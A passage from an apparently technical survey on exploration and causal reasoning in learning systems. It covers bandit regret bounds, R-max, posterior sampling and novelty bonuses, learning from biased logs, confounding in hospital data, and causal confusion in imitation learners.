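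$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

In the same example, this limit is about 1,106 after a million rounds and 1,161 after two million, so the second million adds only about 55. By the proof, UCB1 takes a worse option only when the best option's average is unusually low, the worse option's average is unusually high, or the learner has tried the worse option fewer than $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times, here about 11,000. The bonus is large enough to make the first two cases very rare, and their total contribution stays below a constant however long the learner runs.

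Epsilon-greedy can also achieve logarithmic regret if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the guarantee requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the next best. Auer and colleagues compared the rules on seven problems with two or ten options, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking $\varepsilon$ was almost always the best when they tuned it for each problem and supplied the true gap. No single setting worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance fell quickly with a poor setting. A variant of UCB1 that also accounts for how much each option's rewards vary did about as well in most cases without such tuning, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

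These statements describe averages over many runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, point out that UCB1's regret occasionally grows in proportion to $T$ in a single run, and that the probability of such a run falls only as a power of $T$.

### Why no rule can avoid the loss

In 1985 Lai and Robbins (the Robbins of the two coins) proved that logarithmic growth is the best possible. For options that either succeed or fail, any learner that tries worse options only rarely on every problem of this kind must satisfy

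$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\ln T}\ \ge\ \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^\star)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ is the average evidence that one trial gives against a success rate of $q$ when the true rate is $p$.

The proof compares two worlds, as in the example of the main road and the lane. In the real world, the first option succeeds 60% of the time and the second 50%. In the other world, the second option succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time, so it is the better choice. A learner that gives up on the second option too early will also give up on it too often in the other world, where the mistake loses reward in every later round. To keep that expected loss small over $T$ rounds, the probability of giving up wrongly has to be around $1/T$. Each trial of the second option provides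 about $\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.6)\approx0.0204$ of evidence, so the learner needs roughly $\ln T/0.0204$ trials. For a million rounds that is about 677 trials, which lose about 68 in reward. The theorem describes the limit of large $T$, so 68 is a rough estimate of the unavoidable loss at a million rounds, not a strict minimum.

That calculation holds the gap fixed while $T$ grows. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) contrasts this with fixing $T$ and looking for the problem on which the algorithm does worst. The worst gap is intermediate, because the learner detects a large gap quickly and loses little by missing a tiny one. With a gap of 0.00001, for example, a million wrong choices lose only 10 units of reward.

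With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, at least one option gets no more than $T/K$ trials. Its average then varies randomly by around $\sqrt{K/T}$, so the learner cannot reliably tell whether that option is better than the others by this amount. If it is, the learner loses about $\sqrt{K/T}$ in most rounds, for a total of order $T\sqrt{K/T}=\sqrt{KT}$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a lower bound on this total of $\frac1{20}\sqrt{KT}$, which is about 158 for ten options and a million rounds. UCB1 comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible growth, and a modified version removes that factor. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives an upper bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for Thompson sampling.

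These bounds for UCB1 and Thompson sampling all assume that the average rewards stay the same. UCB1 is also predictable, which an opponent can exploit. Suppose there are two options, and in every round the opponent assigns a reward of 0 to the one UCB1 is about to choose and 1 to the other. The learner gets no reward in $T$ rounds, while always choosing one of the two options would have given at least $T/2$. Exp3 avoids this by choosing at random. It divides each observed loss by the probability of the choice, so that its loss estimates are right on average, and then favours options with low estimated losses. Its expected loss exceeds that of any single option by at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 1,665 for two options and a million rounds. This bound holds if the opponent fixes the losses in advance, or if the comparison ignores how the opponent would have reacted to other choices. It is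 a bound on ordinary regret, so it has the weakness described earlier against opponents who retaliate.

### Rewards that lie many steps away

In a bandit problem, each trial of an option immediately gives evidence about it. In the 20-step lock, no attempt earns a reward until all 20 actions are right, so a learner whose estimates are all zero has no reason to prefer either action at any step. Choosing at random takes about a million episodes on average to open the lock, and epsilon-greedy can do far worse. If it breaks ties in favour of the wrong action at every position and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it takes the right action with probability 0.05 at each step, and gets all 20 right about once in $10^{26}$ episodes.

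An uncertainty bonus alone doesn't solve this. If the learner applies UCB1 separately at each position and looks only at immediate rewards, both actions average zero, so it alternates between them. If it always starts with the wrong one, it reaches position 2 in every second episode, position 3 in every fourth, and so on. It opens the lock in episode 1,048,576, no sooner than a random learner does on average. The learner should try the right action at position 1 many more times than the wrong one, because the right action leads to positions where it still has something to find out. The algorithm therefore has to include possible later discoveries in an action's value.

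### Optimism about whole plans

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, do this by planning in a deliberately optimistic model:

1. Assume that every untested action pays the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an imaginary state where every action keeps paying $R_{\max}$.
2. Compute the best plan in this model and follow it.
3. After enough trials of an action in a state, replace the assumption with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of the next states. Then plan again.

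On the lock, where one trial shows what an action does, the learner first takes an untested action at position 1. If the episode ends, only the other action there could still lead to the imaginary state. The learner takes that action next time and arrives at position 2, where both actions are untested. It continues this way, passing through known positions to reach the first unknown one. It therefore fails at most 20 times, like the earlier learner that remembered its failures.

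The general proof relies on the model never being much worse than the real environment, so the best plan's predicted reward in the model is at least about as high as what the best real policy could earn. If the plan seldom leads to an untested action, the model and the environment agree along its path, and the learner earns close to the predicted amount. Otherwise, the learner has a good chance of trying something untested, which can happen only a limited number of times before everything it can reach is familiar. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, R-max gets within $2\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, the time a good policy needs to reach its average, $1/\varepsilon$, and $1/\delta$.

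A polynomial bound can still be enormous. The proof requires at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ trials of each action in each state, where $N$ is the number of states and $T$ is that time. With 21 states, $T=20$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 4.7 trillion. The formula covers random transitions in the worst case, and a practical program would use far fewer trials and give up the guarantee.

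R-max also works in zero-sum games, where the opponent may try to hide information from the learner. In the two games with the same log, the pessimistic first player assumed that the missing payoff of $(a_2,b_1)$ was 0 and played $a_1$. R-max assumes it is 1 and plays $a_2$. Suppose the real game is Game 1, where the payoff is 0. If the opponent plays $b_1$, the learner earns 0 once, discovers the payoff and plays $a_1$ from then on. The opponent can hide the payoff only by continuing to play $b_2$, but then the learner earns 0.75 a round, three times the 0.25 it could have guaranteed itself.

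The guarantee holds only if the learner recognises which state it is in, knows $R_{\max}$ and, in a game, sees the opponent's actions. The learner must also be able to return to a state often enough to compare the actions there. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state where every action but one leads somewhere with very low value. No algorithm without prior knowledge can be expected to guess the right action the first time, and an optimistic one will try the others, which is a serious drawback where some actions do lasting harm.

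### Sampling a whole model

Thompson sampling extends naturally to long tasks. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* keeps a probability distribution over models of the entire environment. At the start of each episode, it draws one model, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. Then it updates the distribution using the data from that episode.

Suppose a learner knows that the lock has one right action at each position, and that each action is equally likely to be the right one. Every model it draws contains a full combination that agrees with its past attempts. On average, it guesses wrong at half of the 20 positions, and each wrong guess reveals the right action, so it opens the lock after about 10 failures.

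Keeping one model for the whole episode matters when actions can undo each other. Suppose a learner starts in the middle of a corridor, 20 steps from each end, and a reward may be at either end. If the learner draws a new model at every step, it may keep changing direction. When each draw is equally likely to send it left or right, it takes 400 steps on average to reach an end, compared with 20 if it keeps its first draw.

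Thompson sampling can also handle problems with too many options to estimate one by one. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter who wants the fastest route through a road network and sees the travel time on each road she takes. On the drive with 20 forks, Thompson sampling draws a time for each of the 40 branches and takes the route with the lowest total, so it doesn't have to keep an estimate for each of the million routes.

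This example also suggests why sampling can be better than optimism. Suppose the learner's estimate for each of the 20 branches on a route is uncertain by about a minute, independently of the others. An optimistic learner that takes a minute off every branch treats the route as 20 minutes shorter than estimated. But the total is uncertain by only about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ minutes, because independent errors partly cancel. The optimistic learner would therefore spend many evenings on routes that have almost no chance of being the fastest. A sampled model has some branches faster than expected and others slower, so its totals are usually realistic.

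*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves a regret bound of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithms, for episodes of $\tau$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total. The bound applies to regret averaged over environments drawn from the learner's starting distribution, so it guarantees little about an environment to which that distribution gave almost no probability. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reports simulations in which posterior sampling did dramatically better than UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm. It also notes that optimistic methods must trade off efficient use of data against feasible computation.

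### Novelty bonuses with neural networks

R-max and the basic form of posterior sampling need a list of states. A program that sees a video game as images may never see exactly the same image twice, so every state looks untested and the number of trials is useless as a guide. With neural networks, most methods instead add a bonus for novelty to the reward,

$$r^{+}_t=r_t+\beta\,b(s_t),$$

where $b(s)$ is high for unfamiliar states and $\beta$ sets its weight. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the total. Because it values an action by all the reward that follows, bonuses from distant states also raise the value of the actions that lead there, which separate bonuses at each position of the lock could not do.

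A *count bonus* is typically $b(s)=1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$. It gives 1 after one visit and 0.1 after a hundred. For images, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the count in 2016 with a *pseudo-count* from a model that estimates how probable each image is. Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for an image just before it trains on that image, and $\rho'$ its probability just after. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$, then

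$$N=\frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If training once on an image raises the model's probability for it from 0.001 to 0.002, the image's pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100. An image can have a high pseudo-count the first time it appears if the model has already trained on many similar ones.

*Random network distillation*, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty by prediction error. One network $f$ has random weights that never change, so it turns each image into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network $g$ trains on the images the learner sees to predict those numbers. The bonus is the remaining error, $\lVert g(s)-f(s)\rVert^2$. It shrinks for familiar images, because $g$ has trained on them, and is usually large for images unlike any in training. Neural networks' outputs are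 often wrong far from their training data, which misled the offline learners of the earlier section, but this method uses those errors to detect novelty.

A separate line of work extends posterior sampling to neural networks. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents its algorithm as the first truly scalable approximation of posterior sampling that still learns a model of the environment. On the Atari games, the algorithm significantly outperformed earlier attempts to scale up posterior sampling.

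### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test for these bonuses was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first reward, the player must reach a key by climbing down ladders, jumping to a rope and avoiding a skull. Most mistakes along the way are fatal, so random play almost never reaches it. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari games at a human level in 2015, scored zero on this one.

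Pseudo-counts brought the first large improvement. After 50 million frames of play, a DQN agent with the bonus had reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while one without it had reached two. Random network distillation later averaged about 8,150 points after about two billion frames. The same kind of learner without the bonus averaged roughly 2,500, and an average human player scores about 4,750. But on Pitfall!, where rewards are also rare, random network distillation still scored about zero.

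*Go-Explore*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), starts from a different diagnosis. A learner with a novelty bonus may use up the bonus near a promising place, wander off and then lose the ability to get back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached:

1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for those it has visited less.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
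3. Take random actions from there, and add any new places to the archive. If a new path to a known place is better than the old one, keep the new path.

The program shrank each image to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey to decide which images counted as the same place. It returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the game. Returning this way removes the exponential difficulty of the lock. A random action from the furthest position in the archive is right half the time, so the program needs about two tries per position, or about 40 in all.

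A path found this way is a fixed list of actions and may fail if the game changes slightly. A second phase therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the best paths under random variations. The resulting policies averaged over 43,000 points. When the researchers also supplied information about the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held, the average rose to over 650,000.

Go-Explore's scores are hard to compare with those of random network distillation, because it could restore a saved game, which a robot or a car can't do. A 2021 version addressed this by training a policy to return to the chosen place. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, never restored saved states. It combined a long-term novelty bonus with one that resets every episode and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, though it needed tens of billions of frames. After that,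 the amount of experience a program needed became a more useful comparison on the game than whether it could find the rewards at all. Intelligent Go-Explore, a 2024 variant, uses a large pretrained model instead of hand-made rules to pick out which places look interesting.

### When noise attracts a curious learner

Prediction error is a poor measure of novelty if some things are impossible to predict. For example, a learner might get a bonus for errors in predicting what it will see next, in a building with a screen that turns black or white at random at every step. If black is 0 and white is 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. The error in an ordinary room falls towards zero as the learner gets to know it. Once the learner knows the nearby rooms, it gets a larger bonus from standing in front of the screen than from anything else in the building.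 Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. In a simulated maze, Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave such a learner a television and an action that changed the channel at random, and the learner took far longer to find the real reward.

UCB1 does not have this problem, because its bonus depends on the number of trials and falls at the same rate whether the rewards are noisy or not. The proposed repairs try to recover that property:

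- *Ignore what the learner cannot affect.* One method describes each image only by features that help to work out which action the learner took. A screen that flickers by itself then disappears from the description. A screen with a remote control does not, since pressing the button changes the picture.
- *Ask a question that has a fixed answer.* In random network distillation the target depends only on the present image, so nothing about it is random. The learner soon gets used to a black screen and a white one. But a screen that shows an endless supply of different images can still produce errors.
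- *Reward disagreement.* Several models train on different samples of the data, and the bonus is the spread of their predictions. All of them settle on 0.5 for the flickering screen. If each has seen it 100 times independently, the variance between them is about 0.0025, while the squared prediction error is still 0.25.
- *Reward progress.* The bonus is the recent fall in error, which is zero for a screen that the learner cannot predict any better than before. Progress is itself hard to measure when the errors are noisy.

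Disagreement among models comes closest to what posterior sampling does, because it separates uncertainty that more data would remove from randomness that would remain. It works only as well as the spread of the models' predictions reflects that removable uncertainty. If all the models make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar room, the method gives the learner no reason to go there.

### Past data as a guide to exploration

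The methods so far mostly start without data, but a learner often has a log of past trials. If conditions have not changed, the log can replace early trials. UCB1 can count the logged trials in its averages and bonuses, and Thompson sampling can start from the distributions the log implies.

Old data can also prevent exploration that the learner needs. Suppose the main road gets a commuter home on time 60% of the time, and the log contains 1,000 trips by the lane, half of them on time. Roadworks have since ended, and trips by the lane are now on time 80% of the time. If Thompson sampling starts from the log, it draws a rate above 60% for the lane less than once in a billion evenings. Even if the commuter started taking the lane, the combined average would pass 60% only after 500 new trips. A learner without the log would discover within a few weeks that the lane is better.

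Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose a version that limits this damage. For each option, it computes three numbers:

- the average of the new results
- a random draw based on the new results alone
- a random draw based on old and new results together, shifted upwards to allow for bias in the old ones

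The option's score is the median of the new average, the new draw and the combined draw, and the learner takes the option with the highest score. If these values are 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90, the score is 0.62, and a misleading log can't raise it further. If the combined draw is 0.57 instead, the score is 0.57, and the old data have made it steadier. Without the upward shift, a log that undervalues the best option could combine with an unlucky start to keep the learner away from that option for a very long time.

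The algorithm needs a limit $V_i$ on how far the old average for option $i$ can be from the new one. In the regret bound, each old trial of a worse option saves the learner up to one new trial, discounted by the factor

$$\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{3\omega_i}{\Delta_i}\Big\},\qquad \omega_i=V_i+\mu_i^{\text{old}}-\mu_i^{\text{new}}.$$

With a gap of 0.3 and $V_i=0.05$, the factor depends on the direction of the bias:

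| Old data on a worse option | $\omega_i$ | Worth of one old trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low | 0 | 1 |
| Accurate | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5 points too high | 0.10 | 0 |

Old data that make a bad option look worse than it is do no harm and even help. If they make it look better, they lose their value once the exaggeration plus the allowance for bias reaches a third of the gap between that option and the best one. A log that is off by 5 percentage points may therefore be useful for telling a 50% option from an 80% one but useless for telling 75% from 80%. The bound does not discount old data on the best option in this way, because the upward shift ensures that they never make it look worse than it is. When the old data have no value, the bound is of the same order as for learning without them.

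Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, mostly with ten options, over 10,000 rounds and 50 runs. In the basic setting, the best option averaged 0.8 and the others 0.5, and the log held 2,000 old trials. When the log was misleading, with an average of 0.5 for the best option and 0.6 for the others, their method had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, UCB1 and an earlier UCB method that allows for bias. Larger values of $V_i$ increased its regret, but never above that of Thompson sampling without the log. The tests always set $V_i$ to at least the true bias, so they do not show how the method performs when $V_i$ is too low.

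Even unbiased data sometimes hurt the optimistic methods. With a gap of 0.1, UCB methods that used the log could do worse than UCB1 without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the log lowering the best option's score too much. Suppose the best option has averaged 0.8 over 1,600 old trials and another has averaged 0.7 over 44. After 2,000 trials in all, their UCB1 scores are about 0.90 and 1.29, so the learner tries the worse option. Thompson sampling, by contrast, benefits from plentiful data on the best option. Such data are common in practice because experts or earlier learning systems often produced the log.

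Other algorithms also need a known limit on the bias. Li and colleagues cite several proofs that, without any prior knowledge of the shift, no method can use old data to improve on purely online learning in every case. A learner that skips trials because of the log loses reward if conditions have changed, and it can't find out whether they have without running those trials. Measuring the bias also takes many trials. By the margin from the first section, it takes about 740 new trials to know an option's success rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Telling a 50% option from an 80% one takes far fewer, so a learner that had to measure the bias first would often do better to ignore the log. The limit usually has to come from knowledge of what has changed since the log was made, such as the dates of the roadworks.

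## How deliberate experiments separate cause from correlation

A log can mislead a learner when the people who chose the actions based their choices on something that also affected the results. This can happen even if conditions haven't changed and every action appears in the log many times.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. The doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients:

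| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones. But the treated patients recovered less often overall than the untreated ones, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases. If the hospital had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, about half the patients in both the treated and untreated groups would have been severe cases, and the expected recovery rates would have been 70% with the drug and 55% without it. A learner that used only the totals would stop giving a drug that raises the recovery rate by 15 points.

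Severity is a *confounder* here, because it affects both the action and its result. Write $x$ for the treatment, $y$ for recovery and $z$ for severity. The notation $do(x)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the treatment to $x$ regardless of severity. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z),\qquad P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(z)\,P(y\mid x,z).$$

Both formulas use the same recovery rates but weight them differently. Learning that a doctor chose the drug raises the probability that the case is severe from 50% to 80%. Giving the drug to a patient picked at random doesn't make the case more severe, so the probability stays at 50%.

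### If nobody recorded the severity

If the log records severity, the hospital doesn't need an experiment. It can average the recovery rates for severe and mild cases with equal weight, which gives 70% and 55%. This works if severity is the only confounder and each severity group contains both treated and untreated patients. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the log would contain no evidence about how severe cases fare without the drug.

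If nobody recorded severity, only the totals remain, and they would be the same if all the patients were equally ill, the doctors chose treatments at random, and the drug cut the recovery rate from 70% to 58%. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

The totals still limit what the drug's effect could be. Nobody knows how the 100 untreated patients would have done with the drug. If it would have cured none of them, giving it to all 200 patients would have cured 58, or 29%. If it would have cured all of them, the figure would be 158, or 79%. By the same reasoning, between 35% and 85% would have recovered if nobody had received the drug. Its effect could therefore be anything from −56 to +44 points. For one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy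 Decision Making* (2025) proves that the results of a given sequence of actions are similarly undetermined whenever some cases in the log followed a different one. The proof changes what would have happened in those cases under the given sequence, without changing any recorded entry.

Assigning patients to treatment by coin toss removes confounding by severity without anyone measuring it, because the toss is unrelated to severity and any other confounder, including ones nobody has thought of. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this kind of random assignment in the 1930s. Chance still affects the result. With 100 patients in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of about 7 points, and with 400 in each group, about 3.

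### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general result about what different kinds of data leave open. They follow Pearl in sorting questions into three layers:

- *Seeing:* how likely is recovery among patients who took the drug?
- *Doing:* how likely would recovery be if the hospital gave everyone the drug?
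- *Imagining:* would this patient, who died without the drug, have survived with it?

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that even unlimited data from one layer almost never determine the answers to all the questions in the layers above. "Almost never" is meant in the mathematical sense that exceptions exist but make up a negligible share of all possible systems.

In the paper's own example, the totals are wrong in the opposite direction from the hospital's. Survival is 43 points higher among treated than untreated patients, yet giving everyone the drug would lower survival from 40% to 25%. The doctors were good at picking the patients whom the drug would help. Of the patients who died without it, only about 2% would have survived with it. A trial can measure the 40% and the 25%, but it can't measure the 2% directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

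The theorem applies to data alone, without added assumptions. Knowing which variables influence which can sometimes supply what the data lack, as it did when the hospital had recorded severity and knew of no other confounder. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that every standard reinforcement learning problem already contains a causal model, though usually an implicit one. The offline methods described earlier, for example, mostly assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result.

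### An imitator that treats its own guess as evidence

Hidden knowledge can mislead an imitator too. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A *sequence model*, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, trains on records that include the expert's choices and what was in the boxes, but not what the expert knew.

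The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But if the model itself picks a box at random, its statistics imply that the prize is certain to be in that box, whichever one it picks. The real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating beliefs about $\theta$ are

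$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the evidence that an informed expert's choice gives about the hidden fact $\theta$. The model chose without knowing $\theta$, so its choice gives no such evidence. The remedy is to leave the factor out, so that the model learns only from the results of its actions.

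The delusion can make an imitator more confident in an option after it fails. Ortega and colleagues also consider five options, of which the best pays off 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The recorded expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator starts with a 20% belief that option 3 is the best, tries it once and gets nothing. If it counts both its own choice and the result as evidence, the belief rises to 33%. If it counts only the result, the belief falls to about 8%.

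Each version ran three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three deluded runs settled on a wrong option, and in one of them the imitator chose that option 19 times even though it produced a reward only five times. The corrected version, which amounts to Thompson sampling, chose the best option in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the deluded version gets stuck.

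The same thing can happen in conversation. If a person writes that tacos are on the menu, that is evidence about the menu, because the person has probably read it. A language model may guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treat its own sentence as the same kind of evidence.

To leave out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the learner needs a model that includes the hidden fact. Otherwise it needs training that has the same effect, which Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*:

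1. The imitator predicts the expert's action and picks its own action at random from that prediction.
2. An expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what it would have done.
3. The training loss is higher the less probability the imitator gave to the expert's action. The episode then continues from the action that the imitator took.

In DAgger, the learner asks the expert similar questions, but this has no advantage over plain cloning if the learner can predict the expert exactly. When the expert knows something hidden from the learner, neither a better network nor more demonstrations will remove the bias.

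Ortega and colleagues left open how to do this with a fixed dataset. If the imitator's action differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't contain what would have happened next. Switching to another record that begins with the imitator's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been in the other box in that record.

The problem disappears if the imitator can see the hidden fact, for instance because the boxes are glass. It also becomes negligible if the observations reveal enough about that fact, as Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical tasks.

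### When extra information makes an imitator worse

An imitator can also mistake an effect for a cause when nothing important is hidden from it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car that learns to brake from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Like the earlier car that kept repeating its last action, this one learns to brake when the light is already on. If the designers cover the dashboard, the car has to look for pedestrians and drives better.

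De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this input was a small number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds of network predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

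They also point to earlier results from a realistic driving game. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't. But when the two policies drove in the game, the first went about half as far as the second and had nearly twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied a lot.

Their solution is to experiment with which inputs the learner uses. Any of the $2^n$ possible sets of $n$ inputs might be the true causes of the expert's actions. One network learns to act from any of these sets. The learner then runs the policy for a different set in each episode, records the total reward and increasingly favours the inputs that seem to help. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 sets. The method found the right set within tens of episodes because it assumes that each input contributes separately,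 so every episode gives evidence about all 14.

The learner can instead ask the expert what it would do in states where policies that use different sets of inputs disagree. On the two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on Hopper, but it didn't work on the Atari games. Both methods also need each input to represent a single quantity. When De Haan and colleagues mixed several quantities into each input of one task, performance fell.

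Another method varies the starting conditions, which designers of imitation systems can often control. In the car example, some runs might start with the light on and others with it off, to test whether the expert's first action depends on it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses such changes to decide which inputs to hide from the learner, without relying on rewards or asking the expert further questions.

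In De Haan's results, more demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks, which partly supports the objection by Spencer and colleagues described earlier. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describe the brake light and Ortega's delusions in one framework, where a hidden cause produces the misleading correlation in both. For the brake light, that cause is the hazard that made the driver brake. The two problems still need different remedies, because more varied demonstrations help only if the learner can see what the expert was responding to.

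### What choosing the questions saves

An experimenter can also choose which experiments to run, and sometimes this greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose a type of fuse blows above some unknown current between 0 and 1 ampere, and an engineer wants to find the threshold to within 0.001 ampere. If she tests fuses at random currents, she needs about 1,000 tests before the nearest tested currents on either side of the threshold are typically that close to it. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result halves the range, and ten tests are enough because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A precision of one millionth of an ampere takes about a million random tests or 20 chosen ones. Choosing the most useful cases to test or label is called *active learning*.

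This method still saves tests when the readings are somewhat noisy. If 10% of readings are wrong at random, she can test each current seven times and go with the majority. With 70 tests in total, she finds the right range about 97% of the time.

Choosing which test to run helps this much only because each result rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If a panel has 1,000 switches and each works or fails independently of the others, the engineer has to test all 1,000, and choosing the order doesn't reduce that number. Choosing also doesn't help when there is only one thing to try, as when measuring the success rate of a single drug.

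*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts the experiments needed to find a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The paper assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes, the arrows form no loops, the cases are not a biased selection, and each experiment provides enough data to reveal every statistical dependence exactly.

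An experimenter can find out how A and B are connected by randomising A and leaving B alone. If the two stay related no matter which other variables the experimenter holds fixed, A directly influences B. If not, either B influences A or there is no direct link. Observing both without setting either will then show whether a link exists. Randomising both A and B gives no evidence about their connection, because it overrides any influence one has on the other.

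If each experiment can randomise only one variable, finding the causal relations among $N$ variables takes $N-1$ experiments in the worst case. If an experiment can randomise any number at once, about $\log_2N+1$ are enough, and in the worst case necessary. With eight variables, for example, the experimenter can number them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. In a fourth experiment, the experimenter only observes. The total is four experiments instead of seven, and for 1,000 variables it would be 10 instead of 999. If each experiment can randomise at most eight variables, 64 variables take 19 experiments, compared with 63 one at a time and 7 with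 no limit.

The experimenter can write down this whole list before starting. Setting many variables at once accounts for most of the reduction in the number of experiments, and choosing each experiment based on earlier results accounts for very little. If each experiment sets only one variable, adapting to earlier results can't reduce the number below $N-1$ in the worst case, where every pair of variables is linked. In the combination lock, by contrast, adapting to earlier failures cut the number of attempts from about a million to 20.

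Under the same assumptions, observation alone can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated in general but related on nights when an alarm goes off, since ruling out one makes the other more likely. Then both must be causes of the alarm. But if A and B are correlated and nothing else is known, either could be the cause. If hidden common causes are possible, the learner can mistake one for a direct link in the observing round, as someone reading the hospital's totals might. The counts then no longer apply.

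### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Someone who watches the engineer's ten fuse tests learns the threshold as precisely as she does, but it is less obvious that the observer could also learn how to choose tests for a new problem. To study causal learning in people, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) similarly pairs a participant who chooses which objects to test on a machine with a partner who only watches.

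Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, show that a neural network can. This is the main counter-example to the claim that a learner must experiment in order to learn how to experiment. They recorded an expert program working on small systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode:

1. The expert sets each variable in turn and sees how the others change.
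2. It receives a goal, such as making E as high as possible.
3. It works out from its results which variable to set, and sets it.

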